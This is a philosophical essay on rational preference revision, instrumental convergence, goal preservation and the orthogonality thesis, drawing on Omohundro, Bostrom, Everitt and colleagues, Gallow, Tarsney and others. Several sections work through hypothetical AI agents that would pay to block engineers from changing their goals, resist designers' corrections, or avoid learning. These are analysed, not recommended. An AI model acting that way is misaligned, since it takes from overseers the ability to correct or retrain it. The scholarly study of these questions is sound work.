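In all these money pumps, the agent's preferences stay fixed from the first offer to the last. Gustafsson stipulates this because he sees nothing irrational in revising one's preferences in itself. Outside the examples, people revise their preferences and learn new things, so someone who pays to end up with what they started with may not be irrational.

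Suppose the planner gives her bypass plan a 0.7 chance of working. A study lowers her estimate to 0.5, and she pays the consultant £1,000 to cancel the road. A month later she learns that the study counted every lorry twice. Her estimate returns to 0.7, and she pays him another £1,000 to reinstate the road. A reporter who saw only the invoices could not tell her from someone with cyclic preferences. But suppose each fee lowers her utility by 0.01. Before fees, cancelling raised her expected utility from 0.4 to 0.5, and reinstating raised it from 0.5 to 0.56. Both gains exceed the fee, so she maximized expected utility each time, given what she knew, and her utility function never changed.

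A planner's loss shows a defect only if she could have avoided it by using what she already knew. The planner who believed the study could not have done this, but the planner with cyclic preferences could. She knew every offer in advance, learned nothing between them, and would have agreed at every point that having the bypass was better than having the bypass and £1,000 less.

If she had expected the study to collapse when she cancelled the road, however, she should have given it less weight. Paying to cancel something she expected to reinstate within weeks would then be a defect, unless she had something to gain in the meantime, like the traveller in Paris. And if the consultant knew about the lorries and kept quiet, her loss shows that he was dishonest. Gustafsson excludes such cases by requiring that the exploiter rely only on what the agent also knows.

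A change in her ends is harder to judge. Suppose the challenge to her ends lowers the utility she assigns to a working bypass from 0.8 to 0.6, and she pays to cancel the road. Over the winter she meets people who drive three hours a day to look after their parents, a hardship she had never considered. Her utility for the bypass returns to 0.8, and she pays to reinstate the road. Compare her with a planner whose utility for the bypass drops to 0.6 in a bad mood and recovers in a good one. The two have the same utilities at every stage and pay the same amounts. Each satisfies the axioms at every moment, but no fixed utility for a working bypass fits either of them over the whole period.

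The difference is that one of them changed her mind for reasons. Her utilities at each stage do not include those reasons, so someone has to ask her why she cancelled the road and why she brought it back, and judge whether her answers are good. Scorekeepers in Brandom's sense already do this.

She could invent an answer to explain any cycle of choices, just as some utility function fits any behaviour. But her neighbours can check whether the consideration she cites was new to her, and whether she repeats the cycle without a new one. A planner who cancels the road every spring because of the marsh and reinstates it every autumn because of the commuters has known about both since the first year. Her failure to weigh one against the other costs the town £2,000 a year.

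## Why an expected-utility maximizer would protect its goals

The axioms of expected utility allow an agent to change her goals between decisions. But if she foresees a change, she can use her current utilities to judge how much worse the outcome would be, and that may give her a motive to prevent the change.

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He also expects them to protect themselves from harm and to acquire resources. His *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009) explains why they would have utility functions. A program that plays both chess and checkers has to decide how much each game matters, and it can record the answer in a utility function.

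In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized this into the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means because those means help with almost any goal in a wide range of situations. He lists survival, unchanged final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can have good reason to do something, such as fill in their tax returns, without feeling an urge to do it.

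The thesis is still central to warnings about AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) cites Omohundro and Bostrom for the view that self-preservation and power-seeking are likely to emerge whatever goal a system starts with.

### What an agent loses when its goal changes

Suppose an agent values only paperclips and expects to make 100 of them. Its engineers plan to give it the goal of making staples instead, after which it would make only 5 paperclips, for its own use. Judged by its current goal, the change would be a loss of 95 paperclips. It would therefore give up as many as 95 to block the change, since giving up 94 would still leave it with 6 rather than 5. If its attempt had only an even chance of working, it would expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 5 = 52.5 paperclips before subtracting what it gave up, so it would give up at most 47.5.

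In this calculation, the agent assigns no utility to the thousands of staples it would make after the change. Once the engineers had changed its goal, it would have the same kind of motive to protect its new goal of making staples.

The reasoning does not depend on paperclips. Let *u* be the agent's present utility function and *v* the proposed replacement. Let π*ᵤ* be the best available plan according to *u*, and π*ᵥ* the best according to *v*. Then

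EU*ᵤ*(π*ᵤ*) ≥ EU*ᵤ*(π*ᵥ*)

because π*ᵤ* is by definition the plan that *u* ranks highest. If π*ᵥ* were better for making paperclips, the agent could adopt it without changing its goal. This assumes that the change affects the world only through what the agent goes on to do, and that the agent scores both plans by *u*.

Bostrom stresses that the argument covers only final goals, so an agent that learns of a cheaper kind of wire will readily drop its plan to use the old kind. He also thinks that keeping a goal may matter more than survival for software, because if someone shuts down one copy of a program, another copy with the same goal can keep pursuing it.

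The same arithmetic gives the planner opposite attitudes to two of her residents. On her original figures (60 for a working road, −40 for a useless one and a 0.8 chance of success), building is worth 40 and leaving the town as it is 0. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the first resident's traffic challenge will lower her estimate of success to 0.3, in which case she will cancel the road. Otherwise her estimate will rise to 0.925, making building worth 52.5. Hearing him is therefore worth 0.8 × 52.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 42, so she would give up as much as 2 units of utility to hear him. Bostrom notes that in standard models, information of this kind never has negative value.

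The ends challenge might lower the value of a working road from 60 to 5. She would then leave the town as it is instead of building the road, which by her current values means getting 0 instead of 40. If she thinks this resident has a one-in-four chance of persuading her, she expects to lose 10 by listening, and would accept a loss of up to 10 to keep him off the agenda.

### Three ways to score the future

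*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens when an agent can rewrite itself. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function it will have next. In a variant, it chooses its next policy, meaning its rule for selecting actions. The paper compares three types of agent, which differ in how they evaluate this choice.

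| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow | Attitude to changing its goal | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either the present or the future one | In favour | It may care only about surviving to enjoy its new goal |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent | It may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | The present one | The future one | Against | It resists modification |

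The realistic agent values an action *a* as follows:

Q(*a*) = E[*u*(next step) + γ · V*ᵤ*(π′)]

Here *u* is the agent's present utility function, π′ is the policy it will follow after any modification, and V*ᵤ*(π′) is the value, according to *u*, of what it will do under that policy. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later results count for less.

If the agent making paperclips is realistic, it compares 100 with 5 and keeps its goal. If it is ignorant, it expects to go on making paperclips whichever goal it has, so it compares 100 with 100 and may accept the change without noticing the danger. A hedonistic agent would do best to adopt a utility function that gives everything the highest possible score. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a chess program finds a bug that lets it rewrite its goal in this way. It then no longer needs to win at chess. A realistic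 chess program would leave its goal alone, because changing it would make its future self play worse.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function. The agent can still make harmless modifications, such as speeding up its own code. The theorem also doesn't rule out tampering with the chessboard program so that the agent appears to be winning, since that changes what the agent observes without changing its goal.

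The theorem assumes that the agent knows the consequences of modifying itself. Everitt and colleagues conclude that Omohundro's argument works only for agents that foresee these consequences and judge them by their current utility function. All three agents they study maximize something, so maximizing alone does not make an agent protect its goal.

They also point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it if they specified the wrong goal. If the designers meant its utility function to change as it learned more about what they wanted, it will have a motive to stop itself from learning.

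### When a maximizer would change its own goal

Omohundro allows that some exceptional systems would want to modify their utility functions. Bostrom describes four situations in which an agent might do so:

- *Social signalling*: others can see the agent's goals and will treat it better if it has different ones.
- *Social preferences*: others care what its goals are, and it wants to satisfy or frustrate them.
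- *Preferences about its own goals*: it wants, for example, to become an agent that compassion motivates.
- *Storage costs*: part of its utility function takes up more resources than it is worth.

Signalling can give an agent a reason to change its goal. Suppose an agent expects to make 100 paperclips with its current goal, and a supplier will provide enough wire for 40 more, but only to an agent that values keeping its word for its own sake. If keeping inconvenient promises would mean making 10 fewer paperclips, the agent expects to make 130 with the new goal, so it adopts it.

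In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives a stranger example. An agent named Sia wants only to push the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pushing either button makes her want only to push the other, so she can't pursue her goal without changing it.

In these cases, either the change has effects that the inequality between π*ᵤ* and π*ᵥ* left out, such as the supplier's response, or the agent's utility function refers to its own goals. But the agent still evaluates the change using its present utility function. The agent that adopts a new goal to get wire has a reason to change its goal, but it has found nothing wrong with making paperclips, so this is not revision for reasons in the sense that applied to the planner.

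People seem to change their final ends more readily than an expected-utility maximizer would. Bostrom suggests that they often don't know precisely what those ends are, and so want to be able to correct their beliefs about them. He also considers someone who decides to have a child, expecting to value the child for its own sake, although she doesn't particularly like children now. She might already want to become a person who cares about someone in that way, or want a role in life that requires it. If so, the change serves her present ends. If not, it is hard to explain her choice with the expected-utility model.

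### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require agents to keep their goals. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but deny that an agent who abandons a goal makes a mistake. Instrumental rationality, which they call *means-rationality*, requires agents to take the means to the ends they have. They set aside *ends-rationality*, which could lead an agent to question its ends, because Omohundro and Bostrom's argument is meant to hold for agents that lack it.

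In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. She did not fail at her goal on Monday, because nobody offered her cake, or on Tuesday, because eating cake was no longer her goal.

A critic replied online by adapting another example from Southan and colleagues. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish the wall. According to the critic, she is irrational if she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is refusing a necessary means. Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that means-rationality makes an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent no longer has the goal by the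 time she fails.

The critic has the better argument about Marian. If she let the paint shop close on the first day, knowing that she would need more paint on the second, people would fault her on the first day. She wants a blue wall, and avoiding failure at whatever goals she happens to have would not give her one. The cake example is more persuasive because people who look forward to cake usually want it only if they will still feel like eating it, whereas a utility function that counts paperclips includes no such condition.

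The timing argument is stronger if an agent drops its goal at once. In *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, Way defends the view that rationality requires an agent either to intend the necessary means to an end or not to intend the end. On this "wide-scope" view, Marian is at fault as long as she intends to paint the wall and does not intend to press the button. If she immediately gives up her intention to paint the wall, she complies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* notes that she could also comply by ceasing to believe that the means is necessary. Some philosophers object that this seems less rational than the other two options, although all three satisfy the requirement equally.

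Expected utility is more demanding than the wide-scope rule. When the paperclip-making agent decides whether to abandon its goal, its present utility function assigns 100 to keeping the goal and 5 to abandoning it. Abandoning the goal is a mistake by that standard, however quickly the goal disappears afterwards.

In the online discussion, one reader expressed the disagreement as a choice between two quantities that an agent might maximize. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the world at time *t*, and *V*ₜ the agent's values at that time:

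E[Σ *V*₀(*s*ₜ)] or E[Σ *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ)]

An agent that scores every later state by the values it has at the start will protect those values. An agent that scores each later state by the values it has at that time would want goals that are easy to satisfy, like the hedonistic agent. Southan replied that the paper assumes neither kind of agent, because it concerns what rationality forbids, not what agents will do. Southan also found it plausible that people will build AI systems of the first kind, and objected only to deriving goal preservation from instrumental rationality alone. The paper's position on that point is consistent with the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, which also needs an assumption about how the agent scores the future.

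### How widely the argument applies

The paperclip-making agent has a known goal and faces a simple choice, but Bostrom's thesis is about agents whose goals we don't know, in a wide range of situations. Gallow tests this thesis by supposing that Sia, a superintelligent agent, has desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asking which choices those desires would make rational.

In a one-off decision between two acts, an expected-utility maximizer with randomly drawn desires is equally likely to prefer either. But suppose she first decides whether to keep her desires and then chooses between *a* and *b*, and that with the new desires she would certainly choose *a*. She may also care about the desires themselves, so *a* with her old desires and *a* with new ones count as different outcomes. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever of *a* and *b* she prefers with the old desires.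 If she changes them, she gets *a* with the new ones. When the values of these three outcomes are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so she keeps her desires two times out of three. With ten options instead of two, she would keep them ten times out of eleven.

Gallow therefore considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. An agent with random desires is also biased towards acts that leave less to chance or allow more choices later, but Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival or acquiring resources. The bias towards more choices can even put survival at risk. If Sia could either take a safe option that ended the game or play Russian roulette and choose again if she survived, this bias would favour the roulette.

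Even a real bias toward an outcome may not make it likely. People who choose a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to pick either. An agent also will not necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many ends, but not enough to justify the time it would take to become one. An agent may likewise find that defending its goal would mean giving up more than the goal is worth to it.

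These results depend on drawing the desires at random. Gallow grants this assumption for the sake of argument but notes that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. That would weaken the case for expecting alien goals, but not the case for goal preservation. A system that wanted to do its task well would still have reason to keep that goal, because replacing it would lead to worse results by the standard of the original goal.

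Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions the theory of reasons behind Bostrom's argument. On this theory, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it *promotes* one of her goals. An agent who wants to stay dry has no such reason to put up an umbrella full of holes. Bostrom concludes that almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire vast resources, so he needs an account of promotion on which acquiring them promotes almost any goal. Sharadin argues that neither probability-based nor fit-based accounts support this conclusion.

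The objection does less damage to the argument that a maximizer would preserve its goals. We can derive the maximizer's choice by comparing 100 with 5, without first deciding what promoting a goal means. An account of promotion matters for the claim that the agent has a *reason* to block the change, or that almost every agent has one.

Sharadin also points out that philosophers have used convergent reasons for more hopeful purposes. John Rawls argued that people want certain goods whatever their conception of a good life, because these goods help them form, pursue and revise such a conception. Christine Korsgaard holds that all rational agents have reason to value their own capacity to have goals. If either is right about human beings, then people have reason to protect something besides their current goals.

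In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends convergence. Earlier theorems about power-seeking assumed either particular environments or agents that add up rewards over time. Tarsney allows any finite sequence of choices and chance events, and any utility function over the final outcomes. To represent ignorance of an agent's goals, Tarsney draws the utility function at random, without favouring any outcome or excluding any function in advance. Under these assumptions, power is a convergent goal on several definitions of the term.

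But no such definition ranks every pair of options. Suppose the planner can control either the town's roads budget or its parks budget. Without knowing what she wants, we can't say which would give her more power to get it. Her choice is easier to predict if she could control the entire budget, and Tarsney argues that convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

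Tarsney's model supports goal preservation only indirectly. It calculates the value of reaching a position assuming that the agent will keep maximizing the same utility function. The model is therefore based on the assumption that the agent judges its future by its present goals, which Southan and colleagues decline to make.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for an existential threat from power-seeking AI requires a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that neither the leading informal argument nor the theorems establish it. Tarsney's modest conclusion is compatible with this. The argument for goal preservation is therefore convincing for an agent that foresees a change to its goals, evaluates it by its current utility function and can easily stop it, but nobody has shown that most capable agents will meet these conditions.

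### The same case for an agent with commitments

Suppose the agent has a practical commitment, in Brandom's sense, to making paperclips. While the commitment is in force, the agent should take the steps needed to carry it out, such as buying wire. It might also reason, "Only keeping this commitment will get 100 paperclips made, so I shall keep it." This inference looks as good as "It is raining, so I shall take an umbrella," so a commitment may seem to give the agent a reason to protect it, just as a utility function does.

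Practical commitments do support some precautions against losing a goal. A planner who is committed to building a road, and knows that she loses interest in roads after a bad winter, has a reason to sign the contracts in autumn. She also has a reason to avoid a hypnotist who makes people forget their plans. Neither the winter nor the hypnotist would give her grounds for thinking the road was a mistake.

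A good challenge does give her such grounds. Once the ends challenge had removed her entitlement to the road, the council clerk stopped counting her commitment as a reason to buy land, and he would not count it as a reason to silence the resident either. She can't defend the commitment by pointing out that abandoning it would stop the road, because the resident has questioned whether she should build the road.

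Raz, in *Instrumental Rationality*, goes further and denies that having a goal provides a reason at all, although having worthwhile ends can affect what reasons a person has. Such a view is partly motivated by a problem that Rippon, in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, traces to Michael Bratman. If intending to build a road gave the planner a reason to take the means, she could create a reason to buy land just by deciding to build. And if the intention also gave her a reason to keep that intention, every intention, however foolish, would help to justify itself. Brandom can avoid this problem because he separates commitment from entitlement.

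The harder case comes before the consultation, when she is still entitled to the road by default. She expects the third resident to persuade her, and reasons, "Only cancelling his slot will get the road built, so I shall cancel it." Brandom's justificatory duty defeats this inference, since she can't be ready to give reasons for her commitment while preventing people from asking for them. Also, if she expects a good argument, she has some reason to doubt that she is entitled to the road even before she hears the argument.

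She might instead expect a bad argument from a charming speaker at the end of a long day. She can then listen but wait until morning to decide, which protects her commitment from his charm while leaving it open to his argument. The maximizing planner's present utilities give her no basis for treating these cases differently, because she loses 40 whether a good argument or a hypnotist changes her mind.

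A maximizer could still value being open to challenge. Suppose the planner places an extra value of 15 on holding a consultation at which anyone may speak. If she thinks the third resident has a one-in-four chance of persuading her, she expects to lose only 10 by hearing him, so she lets him speak. She would even resist an attempt to make her more dogmatic, to protect her preference for openness. But if she comes to think he has an even chance of persuading her, she expects to lose 20 and cancels his slot. The more convincing she expects him to be, the less willing she is to listen. She could avoid this by valuing openness more than any road, but she would then have decided in advance that no challenge should reduce the value she puts on openness.

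An agent with practical commitments should give a convincing challenger more attention, but it may not. The planner can admit that the resident deserves an answer and still cancel his slot. She can also demand more and more evidence before she accepts that he has raised a proper challenge. The clerk will record that she has lost her entitlement, but the diggers will still arrive on Monday. An AI system that could give and ask for reasons might protect its commitments in the same way, whether or not it had a utility function. Brandom's account would give its engineers grounds for criticizing the system, but to predict whether it would resist retraining, they would have to test how reasons affect its behaviour.

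## Whether reasoning can change final ends

A resident who asks the planner to justify a final end will achieve little unless reasoning can show that the end is mistaken. *Instrumentalism* is the view that it can't, because all reasons for action concern means. If so, the planner can learn that a bypass won't shorten journeys, but not that shorter journeys are the wrong thing to want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes instrumentalism as both the default view in contemporary philosophy and a much-refuted one.

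The philosopher Candace Vogler traces the appeal of instrumentalism, the view that we reason only about means to our ends, to the structure of actions. Chopping nuts is a step in making a salad, and nearly every action consists of steps towards a point where it stops. Vogler concludes that anyone with a reason to act has a reason of the form "this is a step towards finishing". On her view, other considerations, such as fairness, are optional, so a person can be thoroughly vicious without being irrational. But Christine Korsgaard's Kantian theory gives actions the same structure and adds a test, that everyone could act on the same principle. Vogler and Korsgaard disagree about whether any such test binds everybody, and the fact that actions have steps doesn't settle the question.

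Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, sets out a better argument for instrumentalism and calls it Hume's dilemma. Suppose the planner stops valuing shorter journeys for their own sake. The argument is that reasoning did not change a final end, whether or not she had a reason to stop. If she had a reason, she must have judged the old end by some standard, such as whether it made people happy, and that standard was her final end all along. If she had no reason, the change was arbitrary and she learned nothing.

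### Making a vague end specific

Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about what contributes to our ends, not about the ends themselves. Kolnai's *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962) argues that we do deliberate about ends. David Wiggins read Aristotle more generously, taking what contributes to an end to include its parts as well as the means to it. A cloak is a means to keeping warm, while an evening with friends may be part of a good holiday. Someone who works out what a good holiday would consist of is deliberating about an end.

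On the view Petersen calls *specificationism*, some practical reasoning fills in ends that are too abstract to act on. "Shorter journeys" is such an end, because it leaves open whose journeys count and whether a minute saved by a driver makes up for a minute lost by a bus passenger. Suppose the bypass would save 1,000 drivers six minutes each morning but force a bus to take a detour that adds 15 minutes for each of 200 passengers. Whether the bypass serves the planner's end depends on what exactly she wants, and a traffic forecast can't settle that. If she wants to reduce the total time people spend travelling, the bypass succeeds, because it saves drivers 6,000 minutes and adds 3,000 for bus passengers. If she wants nobody to spend more than an hour getting to work, and the only people who do are on that bus, the bypass makes things worse.

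This gives her a new answer to the ends challenge. When the resident asks what is good about a short journey, she may realize that she was thinking of people who live near their friends and their work, not of a fast drive to a distant supermarket. She can then give up the bypass and still value short journeys for their own sake, in this more specific sense.

An instrumentalist will say that she had the more specific end all along and has only now discovered it, which is sometimes true. But a utility function has to assign numbers to the drivers' six minutes and the passengers' 15. If she had no ranking of them before the consultation, even on reflection, she had no complete utility function to discover, and her reasoning supplied the missing ranking.

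A person could specify an end arbitrarily. Henry Richardson, who has developed the fullest account of specification, argues in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, that a person's other ends, including conflicting ones, bear on how best to specify it. He also answers the objection that ultimate ends are a philosopher's invention that ordinary people never deliberate about, by giving examples of people doing so. Such deliberation is likely to occur in planning consultations.

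But specification has a limit, because however much detail the planner adds to "shorter journeys", the end is still to have shorter journeys. If the resident thinks shorter journeys have no value in themselves, he needs a different kind of argument.

### Fitting ends together

He can appeal to the planner's other ends. Suppose she also values a lively high street for its own sake, then learns that half the shops' customers are drivers who stop because the traffic is crawling. Elijah Millgram argues in *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* that people who learn more about the things they want may find that those things conflict, in which case it would be irrational not to revise their desires.

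The resident could then review her past choices. She chose both the marsh and a school crossing over shorter journeys, and now she wants to keep the shops. Whenever she has cared about a short journey, it was because it left someone time for something better than driving. He says her ends fit together best if she treats short journeys as useful and stops valuing them in themselves. If she agrees, she gives up a final end for a reason.

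Petersen thinks coherence of this kind is the way out of Hume's dilemma, because it is substantive enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be an end. Nobody could pursue coherence alone, since it doesn't favour roads over marshes until someone values one or the other. This answers an instrumentalist who insists that coherence was then the agent's real final end. Coherence is more like consistency among beliefs, which is a standard for beliefs and not itself one of them.

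How much coherence can change her ends depends on what else she values. Korsgaard hoped to derive morality from the requirements of coherent agency, and Allan Gibbard replied that there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula who aimed to maximize suffering. Similarly, the resident's reasoning would not change the end of a planner who cared only about the total time people spend travelling. That end is already precise, so she doesn't need to specify it further, and she has no other end that could conflict with it.

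### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's paperclip maximizer is an agent of this sort, and his *orthogonality thesis* implies that it could be extremely intelligent. According to the thesis, an agent could in principle have more or less any final goal, whatever its level of intelligence. It might, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By intelligence, Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general".

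The words "more or less" in the orthogonality thesis allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complex goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only logical possibility. The online essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then using it to suggest that hostile AI is likely, which needs separate evidence.

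Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because his orthogonality thesis requires only that the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning. The thesis also does not depend on Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate without desires. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them.

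So Bostrom could accept everything Richardson and Millgram say about deliberation. He only has to add that a system could become superb at prediction and planning without deliberating about its ends, or without its conclusions changing what it pursues.

### The rationalist argument

Some philosophers who build on Sellars and Brandom reject that claim. Reza Negarestani and Peter Wolfendale hold that general intelligence includes the ability to revise one's ends by giving and asking for reasons. Roden, in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, describes Negarestani as identifying humanity with a power to redefine what humanity is, through the exchange of reasons, and as treating any meaningful intelligence as an open-ended extension of that exchange. One version of the argument goes as follows:

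1. A generally intelligent agent can understand whatever people can understand.
2. To understand something is to be able to give and ask for reasons about it.
3. People can ask for reasons for any commitment, including a commitment to a final end.
4. An agent that can give and ask for reasons about its commitments will give one up when it recognizes that it can't answer a good challenge.
5. Therefore, a generally intelligent agent will give up a final end when it recognizes that it can't answer a good challenge to that end.

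Without the fourth premise, the argument shows at most that the agent can tell when one of its ends lacks support. The council clerk can tell that about the planner's ends without changing any of his own. On Brandom's account of weakness of will, a person can even tell that about one of her own ends and still keep it, by thinking "I should drop this" without concluding "I shall".

A rationalist could answer that an agent which never withdraws anything is only imitating the exchange of reasons. That seems right, but a paperclip maximizer would withdraw beliefs and plans when given reason to, such as news of a better wire supplier. It would exempt only its final end from revision. To rule out such an agent, the rationalist has to show that exempting that end would stop it from reasoning well about everything else.

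Dung (2024) reports in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that Peter Railton draws on research into the cognitive deficits of psychopaths to suggest that people learn to respond to the moral and non-moral features of a situation together, and that neither ability develops fully without the other. If the same were true of AI, systems with high general intelligence would tend to acquire moral sensitivity. Railton does not claim that they must, and the evidence comes from humans, whose abilities may depend on one another in ways that a machine's do not.

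### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a related objection to the standard argument that AI threatens humanity's existence. As they present it, the argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. They say that "intelligence" in the first premise means *general* intelligence, the full range of human abilities at a higher level, including the ability to reflect on goals. In the second it means *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. The conclusion doesn't follow if the word has different meanings in the two premises.

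Müller and Cannon argue against the reply that instrumental intelligence would be dangerous enough. A program that only searches for good chess moves, they say, is no threat. It becomes one if it can step outside the game and realize that it needs electricity, or that it could win by getting rid of its opponents. An adult playing chess with a small child also steps outside the game, and may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it and let the child win. They ask why a machine that can take the first kind of step would be unable to take the second, and they think any line between the two is arbitrary.

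In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) draws a non-arbitrary line between reflecting on final goals and changing them. He agrees that a superintelligent system could reflect on its final goals, and expects that it sometimes would. But it needs a criterion to compare two goals, and a paperclip maximizer considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead will choose the goal that would lead to more paperclips. Broader reflection gives a machine more things to consider, but it can still judge them all by the same standard.

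Häggström takes the instrumentalist's side of Hume's dilemma. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent machine could not see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine which switched for that reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He concedes that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of the kind in dispute.

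He also suggests that people revise their ends because they are confused about what they want. He thinks the addict who robs his elderly mother to buy heroin is one of the closest human approximations to a maximizer's dedication. The comparison supports his point about steadfastness but does little to support his point about confusion. Many addicts know exactly what they are doing to their families and wish they could stop, and nobody thinks an addict who does stop has become confused.

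Müller and Cannon are right that general intelligence, as people have it, includes rethinking one's goals, but Häggström is right that a machine could have the dangerous part of that intelligence without being moved to change its goals. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage, so the disagreement is partly about whether to call such a system superintelligent.

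### Goals that depend on how an agent understands the world

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world may well change its final goal. He is interested in autonomy in the philosopher's sense of deciding one's own goal, rather than the engineer's sense of working without human guidance. He gives two arguments that a goal cannot stay fixed while the agent's picture of the world changes.

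One argument is about meaning. Suppose a machine has turned all the paper in the world, and everyone who might use it, into small bent wires. Whether the wires are still paperclips depends on what makes something a paperclip, and Totschnig thinks we can't predict what a superhuman mind would conclude. More exact wording would not settle the question, since technical terms depend on scientific theories, which can be wrong. If an instruction mentioned the aether, which physicists once thought carried light, we would have to decide whether to follow what its writers meant or what they would have meant had they known better. The planner would face the same question if she inherited an order from 1890 to keep the high street clear for carriages.

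This is a good reason to doubt that carefully wording a powerful system's goal is enough to control it, but a weaker reason to expect large changes. Petersen suggests that engineers might specify the alloy, shape and size of a paperclip without mentioning what it is for. Manufacturers went on making much the same wire after physicists gave up the aether. In any case, an agent that reinterprets its goal hasn't found anything wrong with the goal.

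Totschnig's other argument, which he considers incontrovertible, is that a general intelligence would adopt a goal only if the goal seemed valid in light of values it recognized. Such an intelligence would understand what goals are, so it would know that a goal gets its authority only from the values it serves.

There are two ways to resist the argument. First, an agent pursues a final end for its own sake, so the value that the machine recognizes might just be that there should be more paperclips. Second, the machine might understand that its goal lacks any justification and pursue it anyway. Dung points out that the orthogonality thesis leaves room for a superintelligence that gives the best available answers to moral questions and writes excellent papers on ethics, but does not care what it ought to do. Being able to reconsider its goal does not give a machine a motive to change it, and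 the goal itself will usually give the machine a motive to keep it.

But people do reconsider their final ends, so Dung has to explain why machines would be different. He suggests that machines' final goals may be more like basic human drives, such as the drive to breathe, which nobody revises. He also points to reinforcement learning, in which engineers can choose almost any reward function, however pointless, and train a system to score highly on it. Systems trained on video games have learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce a very wide range of abilities. If it could not, the goals of a generally capable system would be less arbitrary than the orthogonality thesis suggests.

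### From coherence to ethics

Petersen's argument is more promising on this point because it starts from a motive the machine already has, which is to learn what its goal is. Nobody could write down in advance everything that counts as a paperclip, so the machine has to work out, for example, whether staples or clips 20 nanometres long count. Petersen thinks it can learn its goal only by looking for coherence among its possible goals and its beliefs.

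An agent that seeks coherence has to cooperate with its future self. Petersen borrows Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who is like Parfit's man. To save a little money, she books an operation without proper anaesthetic for next Tuesday. She knows she will be horrified that day and cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her present and future selves are in conflict, and Petersen doubts that she is really one agent.

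Petersen also argues that, for software, there is no sharp line between a future self and a separate successor that carries on the same project. He sees no sharp line between a machine and its designers either. They made it for a purpose, so it should see their goals as continuous with its own, and their goals as continuous with other people's. It will then look for coherence among everybody's goals, and Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

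The step from successors to designers is the weakest. A shared goal connects a program to its copies, but its designers may have wanted something else. If the planner inherits a half-built road, she may need to find out what her predecessor hoped it would achieve to make sense of the drawings, but she doesn't have to want the same thing. The machine would treat its designers' intentions as more than evidence only if its goal already included carrying them out. Petersen also admits that the argument wouldn't apply to a goal simple enough to specify in advance. He puts the chance that superintelligence would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

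### Where revision might lead

Even an agent that did revise its ends for reasons might not arrive at humane ones. Häggström lists three claims that would all have to be true to guarantee that a superintelligence ended up acting morally: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that discovers them will act on them. Philosophers dispute all three.

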